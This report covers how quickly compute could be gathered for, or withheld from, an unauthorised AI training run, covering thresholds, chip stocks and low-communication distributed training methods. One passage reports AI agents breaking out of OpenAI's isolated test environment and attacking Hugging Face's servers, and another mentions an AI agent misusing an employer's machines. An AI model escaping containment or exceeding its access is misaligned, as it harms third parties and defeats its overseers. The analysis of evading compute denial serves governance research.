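# How quickly compute could be gathered for, or withheld from, an unauthorised AI training effort

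## What counts as unauthorised training, and how much compute it takes

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, which developers do on thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. "Compute" means both the capacity of those chips and the amount of calculation they do. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI models and hardware. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. This makes chips easier to count and withhold than the other things a training project needs, mainly data, code and skilled people. Governments have begun to write rules around compute, and researchers have proposed stricter ones. Whether such rules could stop somebody determined depends a good deal on how fast an unauthorised project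 could gather chips and how fast others could take them away.

An unauthorised training effort is a training run that a law, an international agreement, a contract or the owner of the machines forbids, whether or not the run is secret or the resulting model could do harm.

Plenty of lawful training is secret. In a note of 2 December 2026, Our World in Data counted 1,102 "notable" models in Epoch's database and found that about half have no figure for training compute, many of them among the newest leading models. Their developers broke no rule by withholding the figure alone. Conversely, a company that announces it will go ahead with a run its regulator has prohibited is openly acting without authorisation. Nobody has to find that run, so any delay in stopping it comes from choosing a response and carrying it out.

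Whether a training run is authorised is also a separate question from whether it is dangerous. OpenAI had every permission it needed to train GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, but PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) noted that the launch came only weeks after a group of AI agents broke out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A student who trains a harmless weather model on a university's machines after the university has refused is running an unauthorised effort. Rules often use the size of a run as a rough proxy for danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities,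 so they choose a low limit.

The actors who could mount an unauthorised effort differ mainly in who controls the chips. A barred customer has to rent or buy from a supplier that is forbidden or unwilling to serve it. A defiant company already owns its machines and runs them in breach of a rule. A volunteer network pools machines from many independent owners over the ordinary internet, so no single owner holds more than a small part. A state that breaks an agreement may have its own chips, power stations and police, with no higher authority able to order it to stop. Staff, or an AI agent working inside a company, could also misuse an employer's machines.

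### Counting the compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs are measured in FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's figures, counts everything from initial training to later fine-tuning. An operation on short, imprecise numbers counts the same as one on longer numbers.

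The Nvidia H100 is the usual yardstick for chips. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, gives the H100's "total processing performance" as about 15,800. This measure, from US export rules, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each operand. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

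No training run gets that speed for long. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from one another, and some of them fail. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that a run actually gets. At 40%, with 86,400 seconds in a day, one H100 does

990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day), or 10,000 H100s running for a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s for the same time.

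GPT-4 offers a check on this calculation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days, and quotes an Epoch researcher who rates the H100 at about three times the A100. That makes roughly 750,000 to 830,000 H100 chip-days, or a little under 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is consistent with Epoch AI's placing GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP.

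The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption. It falls between the 30% that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses for a large data centre and the 50% that Scher and colleagues use in their cost estimates. A 10^25 FLOP run would take about 390,000 chip-days at 30% and 230,000 at 50%. The number format matters more, because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A run that could use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at the same utilisation, would need half the chip-days for the same FLOP.

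Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e. The conversion can mislead because it ignores memory and the links between chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under export rules, has so little arithmetic power that nearly 1.5 million of them come to only about 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. H100e is a fairer measure for training, but a pool of mixed chips can still do less than its total suggests.

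The largest training run in Epoch's database is GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. By the calculation above, that is about 28 million H100 chip-days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive said these were Grace Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk rates Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 as equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 B200s would finish the run in around 110 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or half that with 8-bit. These figures are consistent, though Epoch may have based its estimate partly on the same hardware details. Epoch's error bands are also wide, ranging from a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative cases.

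### What the thresholds require

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a rule applies. The two best-known legal thresholds impose duties on developers but do not ban anything.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not carry such risks. If the classification stands, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine the provider and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

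California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require anyone to tell the state that a training run has started.

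So a company can train a model of Astra's size under both laws without a permit. If it skips the European notice, it breaks the law, but the run itself stays lawful. A run would be unauthorised only if a stricter rule, a contract or an owner forbids it.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a stronger rule. Their agreement, which would start with the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would also forbid anyone to hold more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) together outside monitored facilities. This chip limit supports the training limits, because 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

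No state has adopted this agreement, and its drafters say the political will for it does not yet exist. The ban would start at less compute than was used to train some models that anyone can already download. The drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They defend the low threshold partly because better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of compute can produce, which also means that any fixed threshold becomes more permissive over time.

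| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or run at that size | H100 chip-days at 40% utilisation | H100s for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring begin in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 290 | 10 |
| 10^24 | Ban begins in the same draft | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 290,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 2.9 million | 100,000 |
| 9.4 × 10^26 | GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 28 million | 920,000 |

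How fast somebody could gather the compute depends on how much they need, which varies widely, as the last column shows. Breaking the proposed ban takes about a thousand chips for a month, and matching the frontier takes around nine hundred times as many.

The definition is hard to apply when a firm trains a model abroad that it is not allowed to train at home. Suppose a firm's home country bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, so the firm rents a data centre in a country with no such ban and does a larger run there. The run is unauthorised if the ban binds the firm wherever it operates, but authorised if the ban covers only training on the home country's soil, even if the firm clearly went abroad to avoid it.

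ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can already use the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in data centres outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. These include advanced chips that US rules keep out of China. Those rules have mostly governed where chips go, and ChinaTalk calls the controls on remote access weak to non-existent. If that is right, a Chinese firm's training on chips lawfully exported to Malaysia is not unauthorised under US law, even though the export rules are largely meant to slow such training.

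ChinaTalk doubts that this pool could be used for large training runs, because of the signal delay between China and the foreign sites. A reader disputes this in a comment and seems to be right, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the data centre, and a distant engineer can tolerate a delay. The commenter considers the limits on sending Chinese users' data overseas a bigger obstacle. If a firm broke those limits to supply its training data, the run would be unauthorised under Chinese law but still lawful under American law.

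What counts as unauthorised under US law may also change. On 4 December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed the Remote Access Security Act among pending bills. The act would let the US government control the remote use of chips as well as their shipment. A rule under it could make a lawful training run unauthorised even if no chips moved.

### How many chips exist, and who owns them

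In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100e, counting Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later estimated that chip makers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation. The two figures differ because it assumes that chips come into use one quarter after they are sold.

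The stock has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported on 4 November 2026 that shipments of Google's TPUs alone had reached 2 million H100e in one quarter, and on 18 November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds, chip makers will have sold something like 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, and fewer than that will be running. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months.

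AI compute is concentrated in a few companies and in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

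OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the compute available to five leading developers in December 2025: 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6 million, well under half of the chips then in operation. Most of the rest served other cloud customers, recommender systems, search and smaller developers.

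An unauthorised run could need only a small fraction of these totals. Ten thousand H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in a month, were about 0.06% of the chips running at the end of 2025. Concentrated ownership makes compute easier to withhold, since five companies could together refuse most of the world's supply. But the 29% they did not own still came to more than 4 million H100e, several hundred times what such a run needs. Since a global shortage of chips would not stop the run, stopping it would depend on the people who control particular chips refusing access or taking the chips back in time.

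### Time to gather and time to deny

Time to gather is the period from the decision to start until enough usable compute is running. It includes up to three steps. First, the project must obtain chips by reassigning its own, renting, buying or recruiting volunteers. If the chips are new, somebody must then deliver and install them, which Epoch says can take weeks or months. Finally, engineers must get the chips to work together on one model. A defiant company with a working cluster has almost nothing to do except the last step, whereas a barred customer may need all three.

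Time to deny is the time from the first evidence of a training run until the run loses its compute. It is the sum of the time spent finding the run (working out what is running, where, and on whose machines), deciding (persuading someone with the authority to act that they should) and cutting off (making the chips stop). It excludes any time the project spent gathering chips, or even training, before the first evidence appeared.

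Both durations have to be set against the length of the run. Call the time to gather *g*, the length of the run *r*, the time from the decision to start until the first evidence *e*, and the time to deny *d*. The cut-off comes before the run is finished if

*e* + *d* < *g* + *r*.

The length *r* is the size of the run in FLOP divided by the daily output of the chips. More chips shorten the run but usually take longer to gather and are more likely to attract notice.

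With 10,000 H100s and a target of 10^25 FLOP, *r* is about 29 days. If the first evidence appears on the day training starts and denial takes 20 days, the run stops at 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about two thirds of its target, and its operators may still hold a saved copy of the partly trained model. Under the proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP, stopping the run after 20 days would be far too late, because 10,000 chips pass that limit on the third day. A limit that low would leave almost no time to act once training had begun, so the evidence would have to turn up while the project was still gathering its chips.

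## Why scattered chips do less than the same chips in one cluster

Ten thousand H100s can do 10^25 FLOP in a month only if they can exchange data without long waits. Coupling is how much chips must exchange data with one another while they work. Training a large model is tightly coupled, so developers normally do it in a cluster, which is many chips at one site joined by very fast links. Answering users' questions with a finished model is loosely coupled, so chips in different cities can do it about as well as chips at one site.

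### One step of training

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training proceeds in steps, and each step uses a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers split the batch among many groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. A step then goes like this:

1. Each group runs its share of the text through the model and measures the errors in the model's predictions.
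2. From the errors it computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one entry for every parameter.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same averaged corrections, which makes all the copies identical again.

Groups of chips must combine their corrections to the model before the next training step can start, because a group that went ahead alone would be correcting a different version of the model from the one the other groups are using.

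Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the network traffic for Llama 3.1 405B. Each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s, and a training step took 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 810 gigabytes, and each copy has to send and receive that much in every step, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. When the same 128 chips answer questions, they take in only text, at roughly 40,000 tokens per second and 17 bits per token, or 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated the question-answering figure from a test on 16 chips and assumed no compression in either case, but even large errors would not close the gap.

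Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the better attempts, falls between the two. It can take up to a thousand passes through the model to generate attempts for each pass that computes corrections, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Machines that generate attempts send back only text and scores, though they need fresh parameters from time to time. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test that ran the training in one data centre and generated the attempts in another. When every chip in the second data centre fetched new parameters for itself, each waited 7.8 seconds. When one pair of chips fetched them and passed them on locally, that pair waited 2.5 seconds and the other chips waited 0.45 seconds.

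### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips gets its own copy of the model and a share of the text. Developers can also split the model itself.

| Division | What each part holds | What moves | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data (data parallelism) | A full copy of the model | A correction for every parameter | Once per step |
| By layer (pipeline parallelism) | A few consecutive layers | Intermediate results for each token, then corrections on the way back | Many times per step, as small portions of the batch pass through |
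| Within a layer (tensor parallelism) | A slice of every layer | Partial results for each token | In every layer, in both directions |
| By expert (expert parallelism) | Some of the specialised sub-networks, or "experts", in a model that has them | Intermediate results for the tokens each expert handles | To and from the experts, in every layer that has them |

Large training runs combine several ways of dividing work among chips. According to Nvidia, the delay between distant data centres is tolerable when work is divided by data or by layer, but dividing it within layers or by expert requires chips to exchange too much data too often for such links. Developers therefore keep the last two kinds of division inside a single cluster.

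Splitting a model by layer reduces the data that pools of chips must exchange, but it helps less when the pools are large. Llama 3.1 405B passes 16,384 numbers per token from one layer to the next, or about 33 kilobytes. One group's share of a batch is about 131,000 tokens, so 4.3 gigabytes cross a boundary between layers each way per step, about 190 times less than the 810-gigabyte gradient. But if two large sites each held half the layers, the numbers for the entire batch of nearly 17 million tokens would have to cross between them. That is 550 gigabytes each way, about two-thirds the size of the gradient.

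*CrossPipe* (2025) concludes that dividing training by layer is the most feasible approach between data centres, yet Google and Nvidia divided it by data when they trained across sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that dividing by data works better when delays are long, because the sites communicate only twice per batch, whereas dividing by layer works better when bandwidth is low. This may help explain the disagreement.

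### How fast the links are

The gradient for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes to 10.7 trillion bits at 16 bits per correction. The table shows how long various links would take to send it once, in one direction.

The office speed and the lower figure for links within a cluster come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and the home speed comes from Epoch AI's study of training over the internet. The upper figure for links within a cluster comes from Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models over the internet. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulates a single wavelength of light over 1,000 km of fibre. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026) describes a commercial link between two data centres, and the reference page *multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive on the capacity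 of the company's network between regions. The speed inside a rack is half of Nvidia's advertised 1.8 terabytes per second, because the advertised figure counts both directions.

| Link | Speed (bits per second) | Time to send the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia Blackwell chip to others in its rack | 7.2 trillion | 1.5 seconds |
| One chip to the rest of its cluster | 400–800 billion | 13–27 seconds |
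| One wavelength over 1,000 km of dedicated fibre | 830 billion | 13 seconds |
| All fibres between two data centres 83 km apart | 136 trillion | 0.08 seconds |
| Microsoft's network between regions | Up to 400 trillion | 0.03 seconds |
| Office internet connection | 10 billion | 18 minutes |
| Home internet upload | 60 million | 2 days |

The first two rows describe single chips, while the fibre between data centres serves a whole site, which is the only reason the fibre looks faster than the links inside a cluster. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has external ports for 28.8 trillion bits per second, so five racks could fill the 83 km link. Training across sites still works because each site can combine the gradients of all its chips and send a single total, so a site with 50,000 chips sends no more data than one with 500.

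Distance also adds delay, whatever the link's bandwidth. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of ordinary fibre. Switches add delay even within a cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's network, where the delay between chips in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack.

### The 5,000-year run

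Epoch AI calculated what would happen if people trained DeepSeek-V3 on machines with home internet connections and exchanged the full gradient after every step. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. Epoch AI allows 32 bits per correction and counts sending and receiving separately:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

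235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days ≈ 5,000 years

That is the time for communication alone, so faster chips would not shorten it. The assumptions are somewhat pessimistic. With 16-bit corrections and machines that send and receive at the same time, the run would take about 1,300 years.

Adding machines would not help either. If a step takes *c* seconds of calculation and then *s* seconds of exchange, the chips spend *c* / (*c* + *s*) of their time calculating. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, calculation takes 4 seconds and exchange takes 60, so the chips are calculating 6.25% of the time. Doubling the number of machines halves *c* but leaves *s* unchanged, because every machine still has to send a correction for every parameter.

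A larger batch would mean more calculation per exchange and fewer steps. But beyond what Epoch AI calls the critical batch size, adding text to a batch improves the corrections very little. Exchanging less data is more promising, and methods that do this can cut the traffic by a factor of hundreds, with some loss of quality.

Completing the same exchanges in 100 days would require about 1.2 trillion bits per second, which two wavelengths on a dedicated fibre could carry. In ten minutes, machines on home connections could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

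### What fits in a machine

A machine can take part only if it can hold the model, or a slice of it, in memory. Training needs much more memory than answering questions, because the machine must also store the gradient and the running averages used to adjust each parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, before counting intermediate results. For DeepSeek-V3 that comes to 10.7 terabytes, or the memory of about 134 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Meta used 128 H100s per copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which is in the same range, although it presumably chose that number for speed as well as memory.

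By the same rule, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues mention an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes that can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. It can do so only if the parameters are compressed to about six bits each. Training a full copy would take at least 21 such computers.

Dividing the model by layer gets around the limit because each machine holds only a few layers, but the machines must then send each other the intermediate results for every token. At 33 kilobytes per token, a home upload can pass on about 230 tokens per second, while Meta's cluster processed 2.6 million per second when training Llama. Matching that rate would take more than 11,000 parallel chains of home machines, with each chain holding a whole copy of the model, and the chains would still have to combine their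 gradients. Larger models fare better in one respect, because as their layers get wider, the calculation per token grows faster than the data passed between layers.

### Waiting for the slowest machine

Because every group has to deliver its gradient before the next step, one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Salpekar and colleagues report that with 100,000 chips something fails every 18 minutes. If the entire run has to stop and restart, which takes 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) go into training. On about 32,000 chips, Meta had spent 95–97% of the time training. The engineers then changed the system so that only the group with the failed machine drops out while the rest carry on, and the share of time spent training on 100,000 chips rose to 80%.

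Differences in chip speed do similar damage. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two types of Google chip. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and they deliberately added a further 10% variation. When all groups had to wait for one another, the chips did useful work 84% of the time.

Meta's professionally run machines average one interruption per chip every three and a half years. If 10,000 volunteers each switched off or lost their connection once a day, one would drop out about every 9 seconds. That is not much longer than one of Llama's training steps, so a system that restarted each time would make no progress. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can solve the problem of unreliable and mismatched machines, and Meta's improvement supports this. The solution is to loosen the coupling between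 machines, so that each training step no longer requires all of them.

### A few large sites with fibre between them

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one operator uses several sites, from decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute machines. The slow links and small memories described above mostly affect decentralised training. An operator with a few large sites linked by dedicated fibre loses very little compared with using a single cluster.

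Epoch AI designed an extreme case of training across scattered sites. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect 23 data centres built beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together, the data centres would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million chips. They would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 100 days to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times the size of DeepSeek-V3. At the critical batch size, each training step would take about 5 seconds, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange of data between sites to add no more than 5%, or 250 milliseconds.

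The signal delay around the ring is 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradient takes another 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6 quadrillion bits per second. The total is a little under 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most five days longer than on a single site. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres. That estimate leaves out the difficulty of getting permits to lay cable across many states. Each link would also need 15 times the capacity that Microsoft quotes for its network between regions, but existing links would be enough for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

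Laboratories were already training models across several sites on a smaller scale in 2025. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several pods of 8,960 chips each, in multiple data centres, that exchanged gradients at every step. The chips were computing 93.4% of the time, despite several hardware failures an hour. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97% for the earlier and smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Google has not published the distances between the data centres, and Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 sites were two to four neighbouring buildings. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.

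Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in Chicago alone and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept over 96% of the speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. Sending the gradient in pieces while the chips were still calculating helped limit the loss. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fibre maker Corning, warns that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce utilisation. Nvidia's result counts for more because it was measured, but 3,072 chips is a small run. With many more chips, each step would be shorter, leaving less calculation to overlap with the exchange.

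By 2026 it was becoming routine to spread one cluster across several buildings or sites. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably spans several buildings. In October, a cloud company began selling two data centres 83 km apart as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, attributes the trend to shortages of power and cooling at single sites. A state or a large company that already has such sites and links could therefore split an unauthorised run among them with little loss of speed, and a limit on the size of any one data centre would barely slow the run.

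### One hall or a thousand offices

Suppose two pools each contain 8,000 H100s. One fills a hall, and the other is spread across a thousand offices, each with eight chips and a 10-gigabit internet connection. Both count as 8,000 H100e.

The eight chips in an office have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to train a model of up to 40 billion parameters but not one the size of DeepSeek-V3. For a model with 30 billion parameters and a batch of 63 million tokens, 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would compute each training step in 3.6 seconds. If the chips are spread across offices, each office then needs 96 seconds to send and receive the gradient at 16 bits per parameter. The chips in the offices would therefore work 3.6% of the time and accomplish about as much as 290 chips in the hall. The hall would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the ban drafted by Scher and colleagues would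 begin, in under four days. The offices would take about 100 days, even if nothing failed.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the offices exchange the full gradient after every step, and also on the job. Answering questions with the finished 30-billion-parameter model would use only a tiny part of each office's connection, so the offices could do nearly as much of this work as the hall. They could also train a thousand small models separately without exchanging anything. For these jobs, 8,000 H100e is a fair measure of the offices' capacity, but it is almost thirty times too high for training the single larger model.

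## Training methods for slow connections, and what they cost

The thousand offices would lose far less time if they did not have to exchange the full gradient after every step. In low-communication training, each node (a self-contained group of chips in a run spread over several places) works alone for many steps and sends the others little data. The nodes' copies of the model drift apart in the meantime, so developers usually accept a somewhat worse model in exchange for much less waiting.

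### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, as a single cluster would, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. This difference has one number per parameter.
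4. The nodes average their differences.
5. They apply the average to the copy they all started from, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θ_m for those of node m after H steps, and M for the number of nodes, then

Δ = average over the M nodes of (θ − θ_m)

new θ = θ − η × Δ

where η sets how far to move. With η = 1, the new model is simply the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which means that each update also includes a fading sum of the updates before it. The model then moves further in directions that come up round after round.

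Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. In ordinary training, home connections would need 5,000 years to exchange DeepSeek-V3's gradients. With H = 500, the 235,000 exchanges become 470, and the time falls to a little over ten years.

Douillard and colleagues first tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight nodes and H = 500. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary parallel training with the same compute and number of steps reached 15.30. Spending that compute on eight times as many smaller steps gave 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9%.

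DiLoCo still requires every node to hold a full copy of the model in memory, so home computers cannot be used to train large models with it.

### Making each exchange smaller

The simplest way to shrink an exchange is to round the numbers, which engineers call quantisation. Developers often send each difference as a 32-bit number. Using eight bits instead cuts the traffic to a quarter, and using four cuts it to an eighth, which would bring the ten years down to about 16 months.

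Nodes can also send only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that did this with a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 if every number were sent at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction.

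Throwing away 98% of the changes would ruin the training if nodes dropped the same small changes every time. Error feedback prevents this. Each node keeps what it did not send, shrinks it by 5%, and adds it to the next round's differences before choosing what to send. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round, and only changes above 1 are large enough to send. The stored amount grows from 0.3 to 0.59 and then 0.86, and in the fourth round it reaches 1.11 and the node sends it. Nodes therefore still send small changes that persist, but later, and random changes mostly cancel out.

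In SparseLoCo, each node downloads the updates of all the others, so the amount each must download grows with the number of nodes. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one compressed update is about 2 gigabytes. This is manageable with 20 nodes, but with 10,000, each would have to download 20 terabytes per round, which takes over four hours on a 10-gigabit office connection. A central machine could add up the updates first, but different nodes send values for different parameters, so the total would lose much of the compression.

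Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2025, spreads the exchange out over time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes how the nodes divide the model into fragments and exchange them one at a time on a staggered schedule. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps late. This leaves total traffic unchanged but lowers peak traffic and avoids much of the waiting.

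The overlap has to be short, because late updates harm the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) recommends at most five steps. On INTELLECT-1, a run over the internet, 100 steps took 38 minutes and an exchange took about 7, so a five-step overlap would have hidden less than 2 of those 7 minutes. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports negligible gains on slow connections from overlapping alone. In its tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with the overlap but without fragments broke down after 500 to 900 steps. Fragments make each delivery small enough to fit into the overlap and also seem to keep the training stable.

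*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of how much bandwidth different training schedules need. To keep the chips calculating half the time on a model like DeepSeek-V3, ordinary training needs links of 324 billion bits per second. Before any compression, DiLoCo needs 7.5 billion with H = 50 and 1.7 billion with H = 300. An office connection can carry 1.7 billion bits per second, but a home upload connection is nearly thirty times too slow.

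### Splitting the layers

Machines too small to hold a whole model can split its layers between them, if they can pass intermediate results to each other fast enough. Pluralis Research, a decentralised training company, restricts those results to a small set of values that can be described with far fewer numbers. According to Epoch AI, this makes the results up to 100 times smaller. Epoch AI also reports that Pluralis has used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers.

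With the full 100-fold compression, a home upload connection could pass on about 23,000 tokens per second, instead of 230, for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B. Matching Meta's cluster would then take a little over a hundred parallel chains of home machines rather than 11,000. Nobody has shown that the compression works on a model fifty times larger than the ones Pluralis trained.

### Not waiting for every node

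DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo still require all the nodes to keep pace with one another. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each node trains continuously while a central coordinator collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever nodes have reported. The coordinator averages the copies, giving more weight to nodes that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A node that has dropped out is left out of the average. When it returns, it copies the current state from another node and resumes training.

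How long the coordinator waits for nodes to report makes a large difference to chip use and model quality. In the test with two types of Google chip, waiting for all eight nodes kept the chips usefully busy 84% of the time. When the coordinator moved on after a single node had reported, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4, and its score on images fell from 37.6 to 25.7. When the coordinator instead used spare time to wait briefly for more nodes, the chips stayed fully busy and the scores recovered to 55.3 on text and 37.0 on images.

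The researchers also simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, with each chip failing once a year on average. Training on eight decoupled nodes was productive 88% of the time, against 58% for ordinary training that drops failed groups of chips and continues. Under these conditions, a model with 5 billion parameters scored almost the same on text with either method (69.8 against 69.7).

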